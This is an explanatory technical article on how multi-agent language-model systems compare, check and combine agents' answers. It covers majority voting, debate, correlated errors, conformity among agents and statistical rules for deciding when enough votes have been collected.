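# Checking Agents' Answers and Deciding When to Stop Before Combining Them in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems

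## How several agents' answers become one answer

A multi-agent language-model system puts one question to several agents and combines their answers into one, a step called aggregation. An agent is one instance of a language model with its own instructions and context, and sometimes tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Builders use several agents because different agents often make different mistakes. The simplest form of aggregation is the majority vote, which here means returning the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half of the agents gave it.

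Before combining answers, many systems compare them, have the agents criticise one another, test the answers against outside evidence, or collect more answers when the first few are inconclusive. These steps all take time and money, and some can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### The steps, with one question

| Step | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | The question and each agent's instructions | One answer per agent, usually with reasoning |
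| Comparison | All the answers | Which answers match, and how many agents gave each |
| Criticism (optional) | The question and the other agents' latest answers | A revised answer from each agent |
| Verification (optional) | An answer and something to test it against | Acceptance, rejection or a score |
| Decision to stop | The votes and scores so far, and the number of votes or rounds already spent | Go on, stop, or pass the case to a person |
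| Aggregation | The latest answers, with any scores | One answer |

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) follow a small arithmetic problem through most of these steps in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

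Two agents answered separately. One did the subtraction and the doubling and got 595. The other treated the number of rubies as an unknown, although the question determines it, tried a few values and chose 40 rubies, for a total of 225 gems. A program can easily extract the two numbers here and see that they differ. But a vote is tied at one each, and the comparison doesn't show which agent went wrong.

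In the criticism stage, each agent received the other's full reply and an instruction to update its own. The agent that had answered 225 now accepted that there were 140 rubies, but it subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds and got 560. The other agent stayed at 595. After one more exchange, both answered 595. This procedure is called a debate, and each cycle in which every agent reads the others' latest answers and responds is called a round.

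Du and colleagues had no verification step. A verifier is an agent or program that accepts, rejects or scores another agent's answer. For this problem, a line of code that adds 175, 140 and 280 would reject both 225 and 560, but if the model that misread the question also writes the code, the code may contain the same misreading. The debate also had no stopping rule, which is a rule set in advance for whether to continue after each vote or round. A system with such a rule could have continued while the answers were 560 and 595 and stopped once they matched. It would also need a hard cap on the number of rounds in case they never matched.

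Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalise the process in *Debate or Vote*. Each of N agents first answers a question x. In round t, every agent receives x and the answers its neighbours gave in round t − 1, then produces a new answer. The system's designer decides whether an agent's neighbours are all the other agents or only a few. After T rounds, a voting function returns the most frequent of the N latest answers. When T = 0, the agents vote without debating.

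### Why the agents' answers differ

Voting would be pointless if every copy of a model gave the same reply. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the reply hardly varies between runs. Sampling picks the token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance. A different word near the start of a reply can change the reasoning that follows.

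Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give an example in which Google's PaLM-540B was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Greedy decoding wrongly produced "yes". Two sampled replies ended in "no", though one of them compared slightly inaccurate population figures of 88,000 and 95,000. That reply's "no" still counts in a vote because voting uses only the final answers.

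Sampling gives less variety than the number of samples suggests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 replies from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. On the median problem, the replies were as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among about thirteen answers.

Builders can add variety by giving the agents different instructions, tools or underlying models. When Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on a hundred questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, with an error margin of more than four points. They also had ChatGPT and Google's Bard debate twenty school mathematics problems. The pair solved 17, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11. In an older comparison by Wang and colleagues,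 reordering the worked examples in the prompt helped much less than sampling. One model's accuracy on a set of school problems rose from 17.1% to 19.2% with voting over forty reorderings, and to 27.7% with voting over forty samples.

Variety can also lower accuracy when it comes from weaker agents. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested a plain vote among three agents, one each from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The vote scored 57.8% on MMLU, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%.

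### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a yes-or-no question and five agents, each of which is right 70% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another. The majority is right when at least three agents are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four agents are right. The sum is 0.837, so the majority of five agents is right 83.7% of the time when each agent is right 70% of the time. With three such agents the figure is 78.4%, with seven it is 87.4%, and with eleven it is 92.2%. Adding a sixth agent to the five doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties, which is one reason to use an odd number of agents.

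The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with (odd) group size and approaches 1.

The benefit of voting depends on both assumptions. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, five of them give a right majority 31.7% of the time and eleven about 25%, so adding agents makes the vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer, the vote is also right 70% of the time. Keeping the agents apart does not guarantee independence, because voters who never interact can still share misleading evidence or a common way of thinking. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in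 committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that language models' errors often fall on the same cases.

The accuracy requirement is weaker when there are more than two possible answers. If five agents had answered the gem problem with 595, 595, 225, 560 and 490, the right answer, 595, would win with only two votes because the three wrong answers differ from one another. The right answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong one. Choi and colleagues prove that under this condition the chance that the vote picks the right answer approaches 1 as independent agents are added, even if each agent is usually wrong. In Bay and Yearick's data, the right answer made up more than half of the replies on 20% of the problems but was the most common reply on 45%.

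### Self-consistency and debate

Two papers set the pattern for most later systems. In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which is voting over repeated samples from one model. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled forty replies, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most frequent one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with a single greedy reply to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the reply gave 74.1%, no better than counting all votes equally. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples bring most of the gain, but their main experiments used forty for every question, easy or hard.

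Voting still helps newer models, though they make fewer errors for it to correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared open models that reason at length before answering with models that do not. On a standard set of mathematics problems, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. With one sample, the reasoning models scored about 95% or above and the others between 84% and 90%. The error rate fell by a quarter in both groups.

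In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in the form described above. They mostly ran three agents for two rounds, with the number of rounds again fixed beforehand. With GPT-3.5 on arithmetic expressions, one agent scored 67.0%, a vote of three 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On a hundred GSM8K problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the margins of error for the vote and the debate overlapped. The agents usually converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which they then affirmed with confidence.

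### Agreement, stability and correctness

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the agents agree, whether the majority would change if the system asked more agents, and whether the answer is right.

Agreement is the share of votes cast that went to the most frequent answer, so four out of five is 80%. Stability is whether that answer would stay in the lead if more votes were cast. A model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the most probable one. *CITE* (2026) provides a statistical test for when a system may stop sampling and certify that an answer is the most probable one, which it distinguishes from guaranteeing that the answer is correct. Correctness depends on the question and the facts, and the two agents that settled on 595 would have agreed just as fully if they had both settled on 560.

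*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) pictures a model's answers as a bar chart. Agreement is the height of the tallest bar, while correctness depends on which answer that bar represents. One model can therefore be split and right while another is unanimous and wrong, and ranking the two by agreement favors the wrong one.

When a panel of moderately accurate agents reaches a correct majority, at least one agent usually disagrees. With five independent agents, each 70% accurate, about four out of five correct majorities include a dissenter. In a large panel, dissent remains common even when the agents are more accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that twenty independent advisers, each 90% accurate, produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, but at least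 two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time.

The opposite case, high agreement on a wrong answer, is more dangerous because the votes give no sign of the error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined fifty samples per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on difficult four-option science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

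More votes do not help with such questions. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that adding votes shrinks the vote's error exponentially if the right answer is the most probable one, but entrenches a wrong answer if that is the most probable. In Bay and Yearick's data, the vote levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 samples, although at least one of the 256 replies was right for 88% of the problems.

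That gap limits how much a check can improve on the majority vote by choosing a different response. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured it for three models with sixteen responses per question. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one response was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was present 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among the existing answers would have left more than half of the wrong votes uncorrected. Generating new answers can correct some of the rest, but it risks replacing votes that were right.

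### What a check has to beat

The weakest baseline for any check is one agent answering once. A plain vote over independent answers is a stronger baseline, and it is especially informative for debate, which also uses several agents and usually ends in a vote. Choi and colleagues attribute most of debate's gain to that vote. The third baseline gives either of these the same compute as the check, for example by letting the single agent reason longer or by adding voters.

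The arithmetic above shows why a comparison of debate and voting should account for spending. Three agents that answer and then revise once make six calls to a model. Suppose the revision lifts their combined accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 78.4% to 82%. Six independent votes at 70% each would have given 83.7% with the same number of calls. Du and colleagues' comparison has this weakness, because their debates used at least twice as many calls as the three-agent vote they were compared with. Counting only calls also understates the cost of debate, since each revising agent must read the other agents' replies, and the builder pays for that text as well.

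## Comparing the answers and judging what agreement is worth

A system can count votes only after it has decided which answers are the same. Errors in that decision make it treat matching answers as different or different answers as matching. Even a perfect comparison doesn't establish how much the agreement is worth.

### Exact match after normalising

The method that needs the least computation extracts the final answer from each reply, normalises it and checks whether the resulting texts are identical. Normalising puts answers in a standard form by removing differences in capital letters, spacing, units and number format. Suppose five agents answer 7/5, 1.4, 1.40 dollars, 1.5 and 1.5, and the right answer is 1.4. After normalising, 1.4 has three votes and wins. Without normalising, the program counts the first three as different answers with one vote each and returns 1.5, which has two.

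*PoTRE* (2026) lists cases where exact matching rejected correct answers, such as 7/5 when the answer key had 1.4, and "Option I" when the key had "I". On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models lost marks for writing "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb".

Extraction can go wrong too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three extraction rules gave different scores to the same replies. A rule that looked for a fixed final-answer marker found 1,159 correct answers, and one that took the last number found 1,192. A looser set of patterns found only 720 because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. Such mistakes can also create false agreement. In the gem problem, replies ending in 595 and 560 both contain the correct figure of 140 rubies, so a rule that extracted 140 from each would count two different answers as one.

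Some replies contain no answer that the program can extract. If it stores a blank for each, the blanks match one another and may win the vote. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) avoids this by putting each blank in its own group. Keeping the raw replies also helps, because they can be rescored without running the agents again. *SEPAL* (2026) corrected a rule that was too narrow for answers such as "A: Yes" and rescored every affected reply this way.

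### Grouping free text by meaning

Agents can word the same answer differently, so the system has to compare free-text answers by meaning. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a common method, bidirectional entailment clustering. A classifier checks whether one answer entails another, meaning the second must be true if the first is, and then checks the reverse. The system groups the two answers only if both checks succeed, and it counts votes by group.

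This strict test treats a specific answer and a general one as different. In one case in *PoTRE*, the answer key was "fungal infection" and the model answered "aspergillosis". Aspergillosis entails fungal infection, but fungal infection does not entail aspergillosis. Two agents that gave these answers would appear to disagree, although both could be right about the same patient.

Wrong splits like this inflate disagreement, and wrong merges inflate agreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a language model grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy, and most of its errors were wrong splits of long-winded refusals. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 merged pairs, of which 8% were clearly wrong. It also found that grouping by meaning gave a lower AUROC than normalised exact match on two sets of factual questions,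 by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100. AUROC measures how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. For short factual answers, the extra classifier may not be worth using.

### A judge model's consensus score

Some replies, such as arguments or recommendations, have no short answer to extract. A judge model can read them all and give a consensus score from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' positions agree. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a judge gives such a score after every debate round, based on how strongly the positions converge on the central claim.

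A single score does not show how agreement is distributed among the agents. Four agents who agree fully and a fifth who rejects their view might get the same score as five agents who all partly agree. A judge may also score replies too high when they share vocabulary but differ on one crucial condition, or too low when they reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Even an accurate score measures only agreement, which may be unrelated to correctness.

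### Comparing judgements of each reasoning step

Two agents can reach the same answer even if one made a mistake along the way. Comparing final answers misses this, so some systems check the reasoning itself. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. At each step, a model proposes three continuations, and three agents score each one from 0 to 1 without seeing one another's scores. A visual agent checks whether the image supports the step, a logical agent checks whether it follows from the earlier steps, and a contextual agent checks whether it stays relevant to the question.

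The system then adjusts the scores with a formula. Call agent i's raw score rᵢ and its adjusted score sᵢ, and let mᵢ be the average of the other agents' adjusted scores. The formula chooses the sᵢ that maximises

uᵢ = −(sᵢ − mᵢ)² − λᵢ(sᵢ − rᵢ)²

The first term rewards agreement with the other agents, because it is highest when sᵢ equals their average. The second term penalises moving away from the agent's own raw score, and the weight λᵢ sets how heavy that penalty is. Setting the derivative to zero gives

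sᵢ = (mᵢ + λᵢrᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ)

Each adjusted score depends on the other two, so the system solves the three equations together. Sinha and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for the visual agent, 1.0 for the logical agent and 0.8 for the contextual agent.

Suppose the raw scores are 0.9 (visual), 0.3 (logical) and 0.9 (contextual). The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their average is 0.71, and their average distance from it is 0.11. The system accepts a step only if the average is above 0.6 and the distance is below 0.1, so it rejects this one. It would accept raw scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, which have the same raw average. If no continuation passes, which happened at about 15% of steps, the system takes the one with the highest average minus distance. The adjustment raises the average slightly in this example, from 0.70 to 0.71. The paper describes it as leaving the average unchanged, but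 in general that holds only when the weights are equal.

Across six benchmarks, the model's average accuracy was 66.3% without any check and 70.2% with the full method. Choosing the continuation with the highest average raw score achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 68.7%. When its calls ran one after another, the full method took 3.8 times as long as the model alone.

A tight limit on distance creates false disagreement by rejecting sound steps on which the three kinds of evidence happen to differ. False agreement is harder to catch, because a wrong step passes if all three agents give it a high score. The risk is considerable here because the three agents and the model that proposes the steps are all Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts.

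### What a unanimous answer is worth

Correlated errors are errors that agents share more often than they would if they erred independently. A small calculation shows how much they matter. Take five agents, each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they err independently:

- all five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.1681
- all five are wrong: 0.3⁵ = 0.0024
- share of unanimous answers that are right: 0.1681 / (0.1681 + 0.0024) = 98.6%

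Now suppose that on half the questions all five give the same copied answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half their errors are independent, as before.

- unanimous and right: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1681 = 0.4340
- unanimous and wrong: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.0024 = 0.1512
- share of unanimous answers that are right: 0.4340 / (0.4340 + 0.1512) = 74.2%

Each agent is as accurate as before, but unanimity has become much more common, at 59% of questions instead of 17%, and much less informative. In this example, a four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one, because a dissenting answer shows that the agents did not copy. The majority in a four-to-one vote is right 92.7% of the time. Real errors don't divide so neatly into copied and independent ones.

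Researchers often summarise the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for agents that always err together. In the example ρ is 0.5, so five agents amount to 5 / 3, or about 1.7, effective votes. At that correlation, even a thousand agents would amount to fewer than two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cautions that the effective number of votes summarises lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. To estimate ρ for a system's agents, its builder needs a calibration set of questions with known answers.

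### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

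Accurate models also give matching answers simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. If two independent models are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, they match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. The corrected measure is

similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

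If the two models actually matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those in its group from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

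Several 2026 studies report the same problem in panels of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct, but the annotators were often divided, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

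Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different vendors, were each right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Mistakes in the reference answers could produce such overlap, since accurate models would then be marked wrong together. But when Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference answers for a panel of smaller models, the correlation between the models' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226.

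*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates and compared repeated estimates from one model with estimates from different models.

| Source | Agents | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
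| Hossain and colleagues | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those six and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Thirty estimates from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Thirty estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

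When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Whether different vendors, prompts or personas help

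Using different models reduces the overlap compared with sampling one model repeatedly, as the last two rows of the table show. Choosing models from different vendors adds little beyond that. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, error correlation averaged 0.42 between strong models from different vendors and 0.40 between Gemini models. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared more errors than two from different companies, but only by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

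Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap far more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a strong model and a small open one. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three-vendor panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% on its own, despite having the fewest effective votes of any panel compared. Reducing overlap helps only if the added agents are accurate enough, and in the earlier test by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield they were not.

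Changing the prompt seems to do very little to reduce correlation. Hossain and colleagues compared two prompt styles and found no difference between the correlation within a style and the correlation across styles. Kohli tried three prompts and two temperatures, and the nine models still gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned each voter its own strategy for competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not solve the problem either.

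There is less evidence on personas. A persona is also just an instruction in the prompt, so these results give little reason to expect much from it. The gain Du and colleagues got from personas was within the margin of error.

### Agents that follow the crowd

The errors above overlap even though the agents never see one another's answers. When agents can see them, they may also copy.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. They tested thirteen models. Each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and recommended any it liked. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. Sixteen further populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song already had.

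The visible counts made the outcome depend heavily on chance, so populations of the same model, with the same songs, ended up with different favourites. For all thirteen models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first thirty agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who had seen no counts. Reasoning models herded less than the others. In the original human experiment, later choices moved back towards people's independent preferences in 15 of 16 populations, but the models showed no consistent movement of this kind. The comparison with humans is loose, since people heard the songs and the models only read the lyrics, and taste in songs has no right answer.

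Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models on questions that do have right answers. Each model answered each question alone, then again after being told that other models had chosen a particular wrong answer. On MMLU, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of the correct answers and four unanimous peers reversed 22.8%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options, four peers reversed 71.0%. Some of the reversed answers were probably lucky guesses, but four peers still reversed 14.7% of the correct MMLU answers that one wrong peer had not changed.

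Telling models to resist their peers can also make them reject valid corrections. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested preserved 7.9 percentage points more of the correct MMLU answers, but made models 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. Asking the model to reason before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects where it could reliably work out the answer itself.

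The newest models conform too, mostly when they are already unsure. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, fill a blank in a sentence a hundred times. The researchers then offered each model a choice of words and told it that other participants had all picked one it chose less often. If the model had sometimes written that word unprompted, one participant raised the word's share of the model's choices by 22 points, and ten raised it by 49. If the word had a very different meaning from the model's favourite, even ten participants had no effect. This is awkward for a voting system because votes are also close on the questions where agents are unsure.

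Size may affect conformity among smaller models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with up to 4 billion parameters followed a unanimous wrong group 27.8% of the time, while models with at least 27 billion did so 7.1% of the time. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity, but their smallest model had 14 billion parameters. Models may also conform without a group. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer repeated six times with no named speaker changed models' answers 74.7% of the time, compared with 62.7% for six named speakers.

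Following other agents can also help if they are right. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and found that communication raised accuracy on mathematics questions, because agents with the right answer had the most influence. Debate can still destroy the agents' independence. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents unanimously settled on a wrong answer to nearly a quarter of the questions on which they first disagreed.

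### What to record

A system should store each agent's first answer, made before the agent sees any other answer or a running count. If five agents end up agreeing, their first answers show whether all five reached that answer separately or one did and four switched. An agent's later explanation is a poor substitute for this record. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models that had changed their answers usually justified the change with arguments about the question, without mentioning the text that had swayed them. The calibration set is still necessary because first answers can't reveal errors that agents share because of similar training.

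The system should also store the sources each agent used, including documents, search results, tool outputs and messages from other agents. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where claims come from, because an agent can take another agent's unchecked claim as a premise and pass it on. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* examines a related problem, in which trading agents retrieve many of the same documents. If four agents cite one web page and the fifth cites another, a four-to-one vote rests on two sources, or one if the second page copied the first.

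## Deciding when enough votes have been collected

Wang and colleagues sampled forty replies for every question. If the first ten agree, the other thirty will almost never change the result. When the vote is close, even forty may be too few. A stopping rule adjusts the number of votes to the question. The rules in this section assume that agents answer separately, without seeing the running count.

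### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories, where inspecting fewer items saved money. The test compares two hypotheses as data arrive. For example, suppose a model votes repeatedly between answers A and B, and gives its favoured answer 70% of the time. Each vote goes to A with probability 0.7 under the first hypothesis, that the favourite is A, and with probability 0.3 under the second, that the favourite is B.

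After every vote, the test updates the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of the probability of the votes so far under the first hypothesis, divided by their probability under the second. It starts at 0. A vote for A adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and a vote for B subtracts 0.85. Voting continues until the total reaches one of two boundaries:

- accept A if the total is at least ln((1 − β)/α)
- accept B if the total is at most ln(β/(1 − α))

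Here α is the tolerated probability of accepting A when B is the favourite, and β is the tolerated probability of the opposite mistake. With both at 5%, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. A lead of three votes gives 2.54 and a lead of four gives 3.39, so the test stops when one answer leads by four. A count of 104 to 100 gives the same evidence as 4 to 0, because each vote for B cancels one for A.

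Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. But the calculation treats the votes as independent, so if four agents copy a fifth, the test stops after what is really one vote. It also relies on the assumed 70%. If the model actually gives one answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, a lead of four picks the less likely answer 31% of the time.

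### Adaptive-Consistency

A builder rarely knows how strongly a model favours its answer to a new question. Adaptive-Consistency, an early method for language models from *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal et al., 2023), estimates this from the votes. It compares the two most frequent answers, which have v₁ and v₂ votes. Let θ be the leading answer's true share of the votes that go to these two. The method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and the method stops when the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold, here 95%.

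When n votes all agree, that probability is 1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹. Voting continues at 3 to 0, where it is 93.75%, and stops at 4 to 0, where it is 96.9%. Because the rule always needs at least four votes, a system can request four answers in parallel and ask for more only if they differ. The rule requires a larger lead when votes disagree. With one, two or three dissenting votes, it stops at 6 to 1, 8 to 2 or 9 to 3, which are leads of five or six, whereas Wald's test would accept a lead of four each time.

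The 96.9% is confidence that the leading answer would keep its majority if voting went on, not that the answer is right. It also holds only on average over the prior on θ. Suppose a model gives one answer 52% of the time and another 48%. The second answer wins the first four votes with probability 0.48⁴ = 5.3%, so the chance of stopping on the less likely answer is already above 5% at the first opportunity to stop, and later votes add to it.

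Aggarwal and colleagues also tried simpler rules. Stopping at random did worse on every dataset and model, and so did stopping once the top answer's share of the votes passed a threshold. A share threshold is flawed because the first vote always gives its answer a 100% share.

### Windows and other signals

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (2024) needs no prior. It stops when all the responses in a fixed recent window agree, according to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026). This rule is easy to program but ignores earlier votes. With a window of three, the votes A, B, A, B, B, B would stop the sampling, although the count is only 4 to 2 and the probability of a lasting majority under Adaptive-Consistency would be 77%.

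Later methods use more than the vote counts. ReASC also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and RASC uses a trained network to estimate the quality of each line of reasoning. BlendASC shares one budget among many questions, so whether a question gets another vote also depends on how uncertain the others are. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between reasoning in words and writing a program, and can stop after two samples if the two methods agree. It also runs the Beta rule, in case only one of the two methods suits the problem.

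### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Checking the count after every vote raises the risk of stopping on a lucky streak. Methods from 2025 and 2026 control the total risk over all these checks, a property called anytime validity. The calculation works like a bet. The system starts with a capital of 1 and bets half of its current capital on A before each vote. The capital is multiplied by 1.5 if the vote goes to A and halved if it goes to B. If A is no more likely than B, the capital doesn't grow on average, and Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. A system that checks after every vote and stops when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring A the favourite.

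| Rule | Stops when | Votes if all agree | Votes with one early dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test, assuming a 70% favourite | One answer leads by four | 4 | 6 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, 95% threshold | The leader's majority is 95% likely to last | 4 | 7 |
| Window of five | The last five votes agree | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Betting half the capital, 5% error | The capital reaches 20 | 8 | 11 |

*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) traces this approach for language models to the Martingale Majority Certificate of 2025, which certifies that an answer has more than half of the model's probability. *CITE* certifies only that an answer is the most probable, even if its probability is below one half. It bets against the current runner-up, as above, and also guards against answers that have not appeared yet. After ten votes, an answer with a probability of 30% is still unseen 2.8% of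 the time. The rule therefore waits until the lowest plausible probability of the leading answer exceeds the highest plausible probability of any unseen answer.

On close questions such guarantees are expensive. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, calculate the smallest average number of votes that any rule with a guaranteed error rate δ can need, when δ is small and the gap is narrow:

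votes ≈ (4p̄ / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

Here Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers and p̄ is their average. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, reaching a 5% error rate takes roughly 420 votes. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

Huang and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by using more information from each one. On a multiple-choice question, the model computes a probability for every option before it writes the final letter. One recorded reply gave the four options 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%, but an ordinary vote counts only the letter the model wrote. If every reply gave the same probabilities, the example would need about 31 replies instead of 420. On a revised version of MMLU, the method used 46.4% to 95.6% fewer replies than rules that use only the answers.

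The saving depends on replies in which the final answer is still uncertain. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B favored its chosen answers to graduate-level science questions. Even among replies that disagreed with the most common answer, the model gave its chosen letter at least 700 million times the probability of the next most likely option in the median case. With replies like these, the probabilities add almost no information to the votes.

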